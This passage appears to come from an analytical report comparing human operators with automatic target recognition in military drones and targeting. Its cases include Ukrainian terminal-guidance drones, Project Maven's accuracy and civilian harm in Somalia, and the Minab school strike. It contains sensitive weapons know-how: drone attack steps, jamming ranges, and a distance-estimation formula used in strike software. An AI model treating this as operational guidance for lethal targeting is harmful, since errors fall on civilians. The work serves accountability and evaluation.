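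If the operator performs worse than the classifier because of the link, a better link may be worth more to a buyer than a better classifier. The classifier's 7-point lead disappears once the transmitted picture is good enough for the operator to reach an 85% hit rate. If the operator also performs worse when both have the same input, improving the link would not be enough.

How much of the 7-point gap is due to skill and how much to the link depends on which frames are used to compare skill. On original frames, the operator scores 5 points higher than the classifier, and the link lowers the operator's score by 12. On transmitted frames, the operator scores 8 points higher, and the link would lower the classifier's score by 15. Testers should therefore report all four numbers and, as in any same-image test, use the same answer key and matching rules for the operator and the classifier.

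An onboard classifier could cut out the area around a suspected vehicle and send it uncompressed, while the rest of the picture stays compressed. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels at 8 bits each contains 80,000 bits, which a link of 1 million bits a second carries in less than a tenth of a second. A full uncompressed frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels would take more than seven seconds. With the original pixels in these patches, an operator could correct many of the classifier's mistakes, but could not use them to find vehicles it overlooked elsewhere in the frame. Comparing the classifier only with an operator who watches ordinary compressed video omits this combination, which may perform better than either.

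A whole-system test must also measure response time. If a person must approve each target, the aircraft still has to send down a picture, and the operator has to make a decision and send back a command, however quickly the onboard classifier works. The classifier saves the operator search time but does not remove the link delay. Its full speed advantage applies only to tasks that the aircraft may perform without approval, such as keeping the camera on a vehicle that the operator has already chosen.

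Interruptions belong in the score too. Hobbs reports that some last milliseconds and others minutes or even hours. If the link is down for a tenth of a mission and targets appear briefly at random times, an operator who finds 78% of those on the screen finds only about 70% overall. (Under deliberate jamming the loss can be total, which is why some wartime drones carry software to finish an attack alone.)

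Training simulators can leave these effects out. *Quantitative Assessment of Drone Pilot Performance* (2024) describes one that scored Belgian military drone pilots partly on the quality of the video they obtained. The simulator calculates that quality from recorded data such as positions, and ignores encoding and transmission errors. This is sensible for training, because a pilot should not lose marks for a bad link. The scores measure how well pilots position the aircraft and camera, but not what someone would recognize in the received video.

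### Classifiers on the ground

Many classifiers could run at the control station instead of on the aircraft, where power and space are scarce. A classifier at the control station receives the same decoded video as the operator. In the example above, it finds 70% of the targets and the operator finds 78%, although the same software on the aircraft would have outperformed that operator.

Compression may even reduce a classifier's accuracy more than a human operator's. Designers of video encoders try to discard details that viewers won't notice, but a classifier may rely on them. Compressed video can also differ from the images a classifier was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. A classifier trained only on clean frames may mistake the blocky edges that compression creates for parts of a vehicle. Training it on compressed video should help, but cannot restore detail that the encoder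 has removed.

Grim and Szu (1998) argued in *Video compression quality metrics correlation with aided target recognition (ATR) applications* that engineers should judge compressed battlefield video by how well it serves target recognition. A doctoral thesis by Tsifouti at the University of Westminster tests how H.264, the successor to MPEG-2, affects people who recognize faces, software that recognizes faces, and software that detects people. This is close to the experiment needed here, though for police cameras rather than drones. A military version would show the same vehicles to operators and classifiers at several compression levels and plot both hit rates against compression. If the two lines cross, the choice between operator and classifier depends on how much compression the link requires.

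Moving the classifier to the ground does not improve aiming. The classifier may need only a few milliseconds per frame, but each frame is already old when it arrives over a satellite link, and the command still has to travel back to the aircraft.

### What the operator knows beyond the frame

Giving the operator and the classifier the same single frame is a fair test of recognition, but it takes away much of what an operator would use. In the Army's models, a moving target traditionally needs only two-thirds as many line pairs as a still one. Neighboring objects also help. In the 1980 photographs, observers needed 7.0 lines to recognize a vehicle in a group of ten and 18.3 to recognize one on its own. Agin and colleagues suggest that observers compared the vehicles' sizes, since they knew there were only five types. They warn that real operators would not have that list.

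An operator may also have watched the truck leave a military depot 20 minutes earlier, or heard on the radio that friendly troops are using that road. This information sometimes establishes whose truck it is, and a higher-resolution image would not contain it.

Operators lose information when they work at a distance. Chen, Haas and Barnes (2007) note in *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots* that working remotely can weaken a person's awareness of the surroundings. Hobbs compares the camera's view to looking through a soda straw. Background knowledge can also mislead operators, as it probably did aboard the *Vincennes*, where the crew expected an attack.

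A classifier can also combine several views of a vehicle, follow its path and check a map of friendly positions. Comparing an experienced, fully briefed operator with software given only one frame would be as unfair as comparing an onboard classifier with an operator who sees blurred video. In a whole-system test, each side should have all the information it would have in service.

Testers can measure the value of this knowledge by showing operators the same frames twice, with enough time or other images in between that they do not remember their answers. One version would contain only the frames, and the other would add the preceding ten minutes of video and the mission briefing. Half the operators should see each version first. If the added context raises the hit rate from 78% to 88%, the operator in the earlier example beats the onboard classifier despite the poorer picture. If it mostly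 raises the number of false alarms, it has only relaxed the operator's response criterion.

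## Ukrainian drones that keep attacking after the link is lost

In the war in Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot just before impact. Both sides rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that carry explosives and are steered by a pilot watching video from the nose camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study by Kateryna Bondar, describes portable jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 meters. A drone that loses contact there crashes or flies straight on, according to Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (2024). Terminal guidance is onboard software that flies the drone the last stretch to its target without the pilot.

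### Following an object without knowing what it is

An attack with terminal guidance usually has five steps:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area and searches the video.
2. The pilot picks an object on the screen and flips a switch.
3. Tracking software puts a box around the object and finds it again in each new frame.
4. Flight software steers the drone towards the object.
5. If the link still works, some systems let the pilot adjust the aim. If jamming has cut it, the drone continues alone.

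The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS a module that lets a drone keep attacking after the link is lost and costs about $50 to $100. The software processes each frame on board, so it also avoids the two- to three-second signal delay that FPV pilots can face. Its aim is still rough, and operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest point.

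CSIS divides automatic target recognition into detection, classification and tracking. In the steps above, the pilot detects and classifies the target, and the software only tracks it. A tracker only has to find the same object from one frame to the next, so it can work without identifying the object. If the pilot mistakes a tractor for an armored vehicle, the software will follow the tractor. Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, a Ukrainian government accelerator for defense technology, told Reuters that a simple system for locking onto a shape would cost about $150 per drone.

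Tracking can also fail after the pilot has chosen the right target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked onto an armored vehicle, swerved at the last minute and struck a pile of debris.

Some Ukrainian products classify targets. A kit called ZIR distinguishes tanks, trucks, infantry, civilian cars and several other types, and locks on from 1 kilometer away. CSIS reports a precision of 90 centimeters for it, which measures its aim, not how often it mistakes a civilian minivan for a military truck. CSIS also claims that AI software counters decoys that fool the human eye, but elsewhere lists decoys among the main problems for recognition algorithms. The second statement is more plausible because the CSIS study describes the AI then in use as limited to basic recognition and tracking.

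### The origin of the 80% figure

The most widely repeated hit rates come from Makarchuk's interview in July 2024. He said that most FPV units hit their targets 30–50% of the time, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%. He predicted that AI-operated drones could reach about 80%. Reuters cited no trial for any of these numbers, so the first two are an official's estimates.

Later accounts made the forecast look like a test result. In November 2024, The Christian Science Monitor ran a Reuters story under the title *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* that repeated the figures without naming the official. The introduction above the story said that "early tests" had found automated pilots far more likely to hit, but the story described no such tests and still called 80% a prediction.

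CSIS then reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. It relied on several interviewees from Ukrainian military organizations and companies, who agreed on the figures. Turing Post's *What is Defense AI?* reports the same increase "in trials". The interviewees' agreement is some evidence, because they knew the drones well. But they may have been repeating one another's estimates, and some worked for companies that sell the technology.

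The size of the claimed improvement depends mostly on the operator baseline. Front-line operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10–15% of the time, and that even highly skilled operators reach only 30–50%. Makarchuk gave that same 30–50% range for most units. An 80% hit rate would be about twice Makarchuk's baseline but more than five times the operators' figure for most missions.

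It is also unclear how the hits were counted. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian maker of guidance software, told Reuters that heavy jamming sometimes made it impossible to confirm strikes visually. If observers see 40 of 100 drones hit and 20 miss, and never learn what happened to the other 40, the true hit rate could be anything from 40% to 80%. Terminal guidance makes this problem worse because it is mainly used where the pilot loses the video feed.

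None of the accounts makes clear whether the reported 80% hit rate is per launch or per lock. If 60% of launched drones get close enough for the pilot to lock onto a target, and 80% of those hit it, the hit rate is 80% per lock but only 48% per launch. All the figures are also historical now, since they describe the drones and jammers of 2024 or early 2025.

### Doubts in June 2025

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI drones at scale. It wrote that drones with machine vision still needed people to distinguish targets. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said the drones had trouble following moving targets, FPV cameras could not recognize targets 500 meters away, and it was hard to get quadcopters within range of a target.

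The Institute reported one possible exception. According to a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert, Russia was testing a drone that selected its own targets and did not need an operator to approve the strike. The Institute did not report how often the drone chose correctly.

Meanwhile, both armies had turned to a simpler remedy for jamming, a fiber-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone. The pilot keeps control and a clear picture until impact, so no software has to take over.

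### The trials of September 2026

Two of the manufacturer's complaints match the conditions of a later test. In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced the first large trial of automatic guidance under a single scenario (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). Drones from seven companies had to fly 2 kilometers, acquire a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement.

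This is good evidence that several companies can now guide a drone into a moving vehicle from that distance, at least on a test range, but it does not give a precise hit rate. If the team that failed used all three attempts, the seven teams together hit the vehicle in between 57% and 90% of attempts. That is consistent with Makarchuk's 80%, but also with a much lower rate, such as 60%.

The ministry does not report that human pilots flew the same course, so the trial cannot show that the software did better than human pilots would have. The ministry also doesn't mention jamming, decoys or other vehicles. With only one vehicle to find, the software could pass without telling a military vehicle from a civilian one. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* describes a separate trial in which drones from eight manufacturers flew up to 25 kilometers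 and engaged targets under jamming. A trial that combined those conditions with a moving vehicle and a group of human pilots would be much more informative.

The ministry also announced that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, but it gave no starting number. Defense Daily reported a tenfold jump in "strikes", omitting "successful". Neither version implies that the hit rate rose. If units launched 1,000 guided drones in one month and hit 500 targets, then launched 10,000 in a later month and hit 5,000, successful strikes would have risen tenfold while the hit rate stayed at 50%.

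The increase suggests that the Institute's judgment about scale is out of date, at least for terminal guidance. In 2024 a deputy defense minister spoke of several dozen AI systems on the market. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the armed forces were using more than 70, and over 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI drones. These counts don't show what share of attacks use the software. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reports that military units will decide for each mission whether to use it.

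There is less evidence of progress on the Institute's other point, that the drones cannot distinguish targets independently. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a 2026 article based on interviews, one expert says that AI selects and recognizes targets in nearly every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian drone units publicize. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman more cautiously describes software that compares the camera image with stored examples and steers towards the target, without understanding the situation as an operator would. The two accounts are partly compatible, because matching an image to a stored example is a form of classification. This matching may work well on a road full of military trucks but badly where civilians drive similar ones.

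Better training data may help. Ukraine has opened its battlefield data to British companies that develop AI drones (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*).

### A Swedish drone that selected its own target

In January 2026, a drone at a snow-covered test range in Sweden selected its own target. It was part of a program by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors and used software from a Swedish startup, Scaleout Systems. The drone found several objects, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320.

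People still set the limits of the mission and pressed the start button. The software then finished the mission without further instructions, and a pilot standing by did not intervene. The drone kept its radio link throughout, so the flight did not test the software with the link cut.

In Ukrainian terminal guidance, a pilot usually looks at the object and commits the drone to it. The Swedish system differs mainly in leaving identification to a classifier, which decides which objects meet ranking criteria that people chose beforehand. If the classifier labels a snowplow as an armored engineering vehicle, the ranking may put the snowplow first. Scaleout also describes software that loses sight of a target, flies to its last known position and looks for it again, so it could pick up a different vehicle.

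A classification error can even affect the aim. In another strike test that Tom's Hardware describes, Scaleout's software could estimate distance from an object's known size:

distance = focal length in pixels × true size ÷ size in the image in pixels

If the software mistakes a 4.5-meter-long car for a 7.5-meter-long vehicle, it will estimate the distance to the car as 500 meters when the car is 300 meters away. A simple tracker that keeps the object centered does not need to estimate distance.

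The demonstration is one success on a prepared range, which is very little evidence of accuracy. A system that selected the right vehicle only half the time would have an even chance of the same result. The system is also not the first weapon to select its own target. TechRadar points out that Israel's Harpy has targeted radar transmitters since the 1990s. But a radar can be identified by its signal, while a system using a camera has to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones that may look much like them.

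### What a hit rate measures

In accounts of the war in Ukraine, a hit rate is the share of attacks that strike the chosen object, not the share of real targets that an observer reports. It combines the quality of the guidance, the strength of the jamming and the skill of the pilot. Testers could separate these by flying the same drones on the same course under different conditions. The results might look like this invented example:

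| | No jamming | Jamming near the target |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced pilot, manual control | 75% | 25% |
| New pilot, manual control | 40% | 10% |
| Either pilot, with terminal guidance | 80% | 75% |

Here, guidance adds only 5 percentage points for the experienced pilot without jamming, but 50 with it. For the new pilot, it adds 40 points even without jamming. The gain for new pilots matters because pilots are scarce. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), a trainer says that a newcomer needs at least three months to reach beginner level, whereas CSIS reports that people can learn the autonomous functions in a day or less. Records from fiber-optic drones could provide a wartime estimate of performance under manual control without jamming, although the cable causes other problems.

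None of the percentages in the table measures how often the chosen object was a legitimate target. If pilots misidentify the object in 50 of 1,000 attacks and have a hit rate of 40%, they will strike about 20 wrong objects. Guidance that raises the hit rate to 80% will double that number to about 40, although mistakes will still make up 5% of hits.

That share could also rise, because a pilot with a working link sees the object more clearly as the drone approaches and can turn away. Nobody can call off the attack when the drone is using terminal guidance without a link. If pilots under manual control noticed half of their mistakes in time, they would strike only 10 wrong objects.

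Jamming can force the pilot to commit to a target while it is tiny on the screen. With a camera 640 pixels wide and a 90-degree field of view, a vehicle 2.5 meters high is less than 3 pixels tall at 300 meters. Johnson's four line pairs for recognition require at least 8 pixels, which this vehicle reaches only at 100 meters, well inside the jammed area. A camera with twice as many pixels across and a 45-degree view would show it about 13 pixels tall at 300 meters. A reconnaissance drone may also have identified the vehicle beforehand, so the identification can be good even when the nose camera is poor.

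As with Patriot and the Vincennes, calculating an error rate would require a record of every misidentification, including those in attacks that missed or that pilots called off.

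## Project Maven: test scores and strike records

Public test scores for Project Maven, the Pentagon's main program for using AI in targeting, show how often people and software identified objects correctly. Hit rates from Ukraine don't show this. Analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time, and Maven was correct about 60% of the time. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarizes Bloomberg's February 2024 report of these figures. US forces have also used Maven in several wars, so the test scores can be compared with strike records.

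### What Maven detects and who checks it

The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 to sort through drone video with computer vision. Google worked on it first but pulled out in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over. The name now covers both the detection models, which come from several companies, and the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that shows the models' output on a map with other data. The 60% figure is for the models, while most claims about Maven's speed are about the platform.

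The models mark military equipment such as aircraft and tanks, and highlight changes that may reveal a new base. They have helped US forces find ships in the Red Sea, rocket launchers in Yemen and possible airstrike targets in Iraq and Syria. The map outlines potential targets in yellow, and outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. A school presumably gets a blue outline only if the underlying data list it as one.

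Project Maven provides aided target recognition, followed by a series of human approvals. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), the software highlights images, and intelligence analysts review them. Decision-makers then choose targets, a firing unit attacks, and analysts examine the damage.

### What 84% against 60% leaves open

The scores came without the details needed to interpret them. It is unclear whether the analysts and the software saw the same images, how many analysts took part, how long they had, or whether "identified" meant spotting a tank or naming its type. The number of objects also matters, because a gap of 24 percentage points could be due to chance with about 20 objects but almost certainly would not be with 100.

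The missing false-alarm rates could reverse the ranking. If the two percentages are hit rates, and the analysts mistook 20% of non-targets for targets while Maven mistook only 2%, the analysts' d′ would be about 1.8 and Maven's about 2.3. Maven would be better at telling targets from non-targets, and would miss more targets only because its threshold was stricter. If both had the same false-alarm rate, the analysts would be clearly better.

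The scores also do not show what share of the objects the analysts and Maven could find together. The analysts missed 16%, and Maven may have found all, some or none of those objects, so the combined share could be anywhere from 84% to 100%.

The 60% figure also applies to only one version of the software. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle in which developers build, test and update Maven with the soldiers who use it. If they have kept up that pace, they have completed about eleven cycles since Bloomberg's report. The figures published since then mostly measure Maven's speed, so it is unclear whether its accuracy has caught up with the analysts'.

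### Models on unfamiliar ground

Maven's training data emphasized deserts, and its success rate drops elsewhere. In new terrain with uncertain conditions, the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, according to Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays her figures from The Intercept.

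Unfamiliar terrain causes distribution shift, and compressed video can too. A model trained on desert footage learns whatever distinguishes vehicles from desert in that footage, which may include a sharp shadow on pale, even ground. Under trees, there may be no such shadow, and leaves may cover half the vehicle. The vehicle's shape would be a better guide there, but training did not favor shape over shadow, because the shadow worked just as well in the desert.

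A single accuracy figure can therefore depend more on the mix of places in the test than on the quality of the model. If a model finds 70% of vehicles in desert and 30% in jungle, it scores 66% when nine images in ten show desert and 34% when nine in ten show jungle. People also do worse in jungle, though probably by less, since most of them have seen a truck under trees. A buyer should test both the model and people in the region where the military plans to use the software.

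Developers can correct some drops in performance, but someone has to notice them first. Soldiers told Probasco's team that an algorithm had degraded when the weather changed, and that they worked with the developers to improve it. People can see what the software missed during an exercise because they know where the practice targets are, but in a war a missed vehicle may never be recorded in the data.

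*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, reports that Colonel Drew Cukor, who led Maven, pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in wars. He argued that this was the only way to improve them and to teach troops how to use them. Distribution shift partly supports his argument, because footage from the war zone is the best training material. But the same shift means that the software is likely to perform worst when it first arrives, when its users know least about its mistakes.

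### More targets in less time

An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs Maven, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that large language models had then raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives 1,000 and 5,000 as the numbers of targets the system can process, which is a weaker claim because people may reject a target the system has processed. In either version, the numbers measure capacity, not how many of the targets are correct.

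Probasco reports that, with Maven, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne's targeting cell matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. Army leaders hope that Maven will help units make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, or 24 seconds from each of three people.

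Higher speed does not necessarily mean less review. Without the software, staff collect data, request permission and match weapons to targets by hand, and automating those steps does not reduce the time spent looking at an image. Suppose an analyst who used to approve 30 targets an hour now approves 80, and so spends 45 seconds on each instead of 120. If the software eliminated steps that took 90 of the 120 seconds, the analyst can now study each image for 45 seconds instead of 30. If those steps took only 30 seconds, the time for studying each image has fallen from 90 seconds to 45.

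Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was skeptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target. This is only one case, though, and accepting quickly is reasonable if the flags are nearly always right. We can't tell from the 60% score whether they are, because it may reflect missed objects rather than wrong flags.

Even if reviewers stay equally careful, more approvals produce more mistakes. If 2% of approvals are wrong, 100 approvals a day include two mistakes and 5,000 include 100. The Army could test its reviewers by mixing known non-targets into the queue during an exercise and counting how many they accept at different speeds.

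### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017, according to Manson, the military introduced Maven at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia, a base for US special forces. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looks at civilian harm before and after that date. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, published the investigation in November 2026 together with The Intercept, where it appeared as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's summary gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

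| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher average death toll per strike, which one or two unusually deadly strikes could explain.

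The share of strikes that harmed civilians is less sensitive to a single disaster. It rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to just over one in five of 153 (about 31). If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large roughly a quarter of the time, so the counts are only weak evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous, whatever the cause.

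The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived. Strikes had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. President Trump then designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The military also came to rely more on private contractors. Looser rules alone would be expected to increase both the number of strikes and the harm per strike, and both rose, according to the counts.

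The number of strikes was rising before Maven could have affected it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the number the year before, according to its reporting archived in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of Trump's first year.

Later strike totals also changed more with the president than with the software. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* reports 48 strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. Strikes fell by about three-quarters under Biden, even though the Army kept developing Maven.

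Maven may still have contributed. Shabibi notes that an increase in strikes is consistent with its purpose, which includes finding more targets more quickly. Looser rules allowed commanders to attack more targets, and Maven could have supplied those targets. To separate the two causes, researchers could compare months with the new rules but no Maven to months with both, although such a short period would contain few harmful strikes. Distribution shift is an unlikely cause here, because Maven's models first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

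Shabibi also correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but this comparison could hardly have detected an improvement. If Maven had assisted a fifth of the later strikes and halved their risk of civilian harm from 20% to 10%, the overall risk would have fallen only to 18%, or about three fewer strikes causing civilian harm out of 153. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians, but the published reply includes no strike data.

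### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) attributes the strike to a US "targeting error" and puts the death toll at 175 or more. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* later reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children.

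*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites unnamed former officers and people familiar with the campaign. In March, they blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for the strike, which many had first blamed on AI. The compound had probably been on a target list that the US had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database, and reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the entry. Albergotti adds that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake.

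Later reports show that at least one analyst had noticed the site changing. Satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by about 2017, and a football field a year later. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The 2019 observation might well have counted as a success in a scored test of image analysts, but the military failed to pass it on to the people who chose the targets.

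In September, Bloomberg described the findings of the Pentagon's unreleased internal inquiry. According to Free Press Journal's summary, officials blamed outdated intelligence, a rushed target list, cuts in civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At Central Command, which ran the campaign, the team responsible for limiting civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require such a review.

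The officials also said that some of the command's staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company reportedly added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, which suggests that Maven could not do this reliably before.

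If the officials are right, the staff assumed the entry was sound because the software gave no warning, although Palantir says the software was not meant to check it. Neither the cadet survey nor the robot experiment tested this form of automation bias.

Reports differ on Maven's role in choosing the school. Albergotti's sources say people made the target list, while Free Press Journal says the site went through Maven and was among the recommended targets for the first day. Both accounts can be true, since software that ranks a list can rank highly a target that people included by mistake. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting establishes that AI independently decided to attack a school.

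A test from November 2026 casts doubt on Albergotti's claim that AI would have been unlikely to make the error. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, gave models from eight companies simulated targeting tasks. *Цивилни, линейки и училища са военни цели* (2026), from the Bulgarian outlet Actualno, reports that many of the models regularly identified the Minab school as a military target from satellite images taken in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often. Anthropic responded that the test concerned Claude's ability to recognize images, not its role in any real operation.

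The test only partly answers Albergotti, who also had in mind software that compares old and new images or searches the internet. It used general-purpose commercial models, not Maven's own detectors, and it provides no human score for comparison. A better test would show analysts and models the same images of military sites and former military sites now in civilian use. It would need both kinds because a model that called every site civilian would classify Minab correctly even if it could not tell the two apart.

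On September 16, witnesses discussed human approval of AI targeting before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge a recommendation. The Minab case supports her point about information. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used roughly seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, so even a careful reviewer could have approved the strike.

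### What strike records leave out

To score operators, investigators have to know what each object was, and the parties to a war often disagree about that. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. A detection test would count the vehicle as a hit for Maven and a miss for the human observers, even if Barakat is right and the strike was a mistake.

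The records from Somalia are also in dispute. The Pentagon told Congress that its operations there caused no civilian casualties in 2017. Amnesty International rejected this after investigating five strikes, according to Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019). Africa Command has confirmed that it carried out strikes near Jamaame in November 2025 but found too little evidence to link them to reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 deaths there but could not determine who had caused each one, because ground forces were also fighting in the area.

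The share of attacks counted as harming civilians depends on the standard of proof. By early 2020 Airwars had listed 280 US attacks in Somalia since 2007, 204 of them acknowledged by the military, according to The Intercept (2020). Someone alleged civilian harm in 61 events, and in 31 of those Africa Command had confirmed it or Airwars had found at least two credible sources. The share is 22% if every allegation counts and 11% if only those 31 do. That difference is larger than the rise from one in seven to one in five after Maven arrived.

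Public records also omit the targets that analysts rejected. Suppose a unit carries out 100 strikes and ten hit civilian sites. If its analysts considered 20 civilian sites and wrongly approved ten, their false-alarm rate was 50%. If they considered 1,000 and wrongly approved ten, it was 1%. The strike record is the same in both cases. It leaves out military sites that the analysts wrongly dismissed, so nobody can calculate a hit rate from it either.

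Secrecy about Maven makes it even harder to compare people working with and without it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't tell which of the 153 later strikes in Somalia used Maven. In Iran, by contrast, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which leaves almost no strikes without it for comparison.

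The military could measure accuracy better with its own data. Maven handles a target from first review to final approval and can store the damage assessments afterwards. The Minab investigators also examined computer logs. An independent team could draw a random sample of sites from such records, including sites that reviewers rejected, and establish what each one was without seeing the original decision. It could then calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates for the analysts and for the software's recommendations on the same sites.

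## Proposals to make human performance the legal standard

The simplest proposal, made by some lawyers and engineers, is that an autonomous weapon is acceptable if it distinguishes civilians from combatants at least as well as a soldier would. If an independent team sampled Maven's records and found that the software misidentified fewer civilian sites than the analysts did, the proposal's supporters would see that as a reason to let software select and attack targets by itself.

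### The case for comparing weapons with soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2013 that soldiers have a "dismal record" of obeying the law of war, and that using machines that spare more civilians could become "a moral requirement". Trabucco and Heller build on his argument in *Beyond the Ban*. They write that supporters and opponents of a ban both care whether machines can obey the law better than soldiers, but discuss almost nothing except the machines.

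Trabucco and Heller want researchers to list the mental tasks that each legal rule demands. To spare a civilian truck, for example, an attacker has to recognize a vehicle, see that it is a truck and not a tank, see that it is civilian, and realize that it carries building supplies and not ammunition. Researchers would then measure how well soldiers and machines perform these tasks and work out which does better in which situations, but Trabucco and Heller do not propose a pass mark.

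The other example is a real incident from Afghanistan. US soldiers saw women and girls cutting grass with sickles in an area where enemy forces had attacked before. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns. They also took the group for men, because the women were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all aged six to seventeen.

Such mistakes have several psychological explanations. Stress narrows attention, and heat, noise and lost sleep impair thinking. Tank gunners identify vehicles less accurately when they have to listen to the commander while searching. In one experiment, people who held a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. A machine has no fear and does not tire, so it could wait for a better view even at the risk of being destroyed.

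There is good evidence that soldiers make identification errors in combat, but the statistics Trabucco and Heller cite do not show how often. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armored vehicles lost, or 77%. The share is so high partly because only eight were lost in other ways. If 100 had been lost in other ways, the same 27 vehicles would have made up 21% of the losses.

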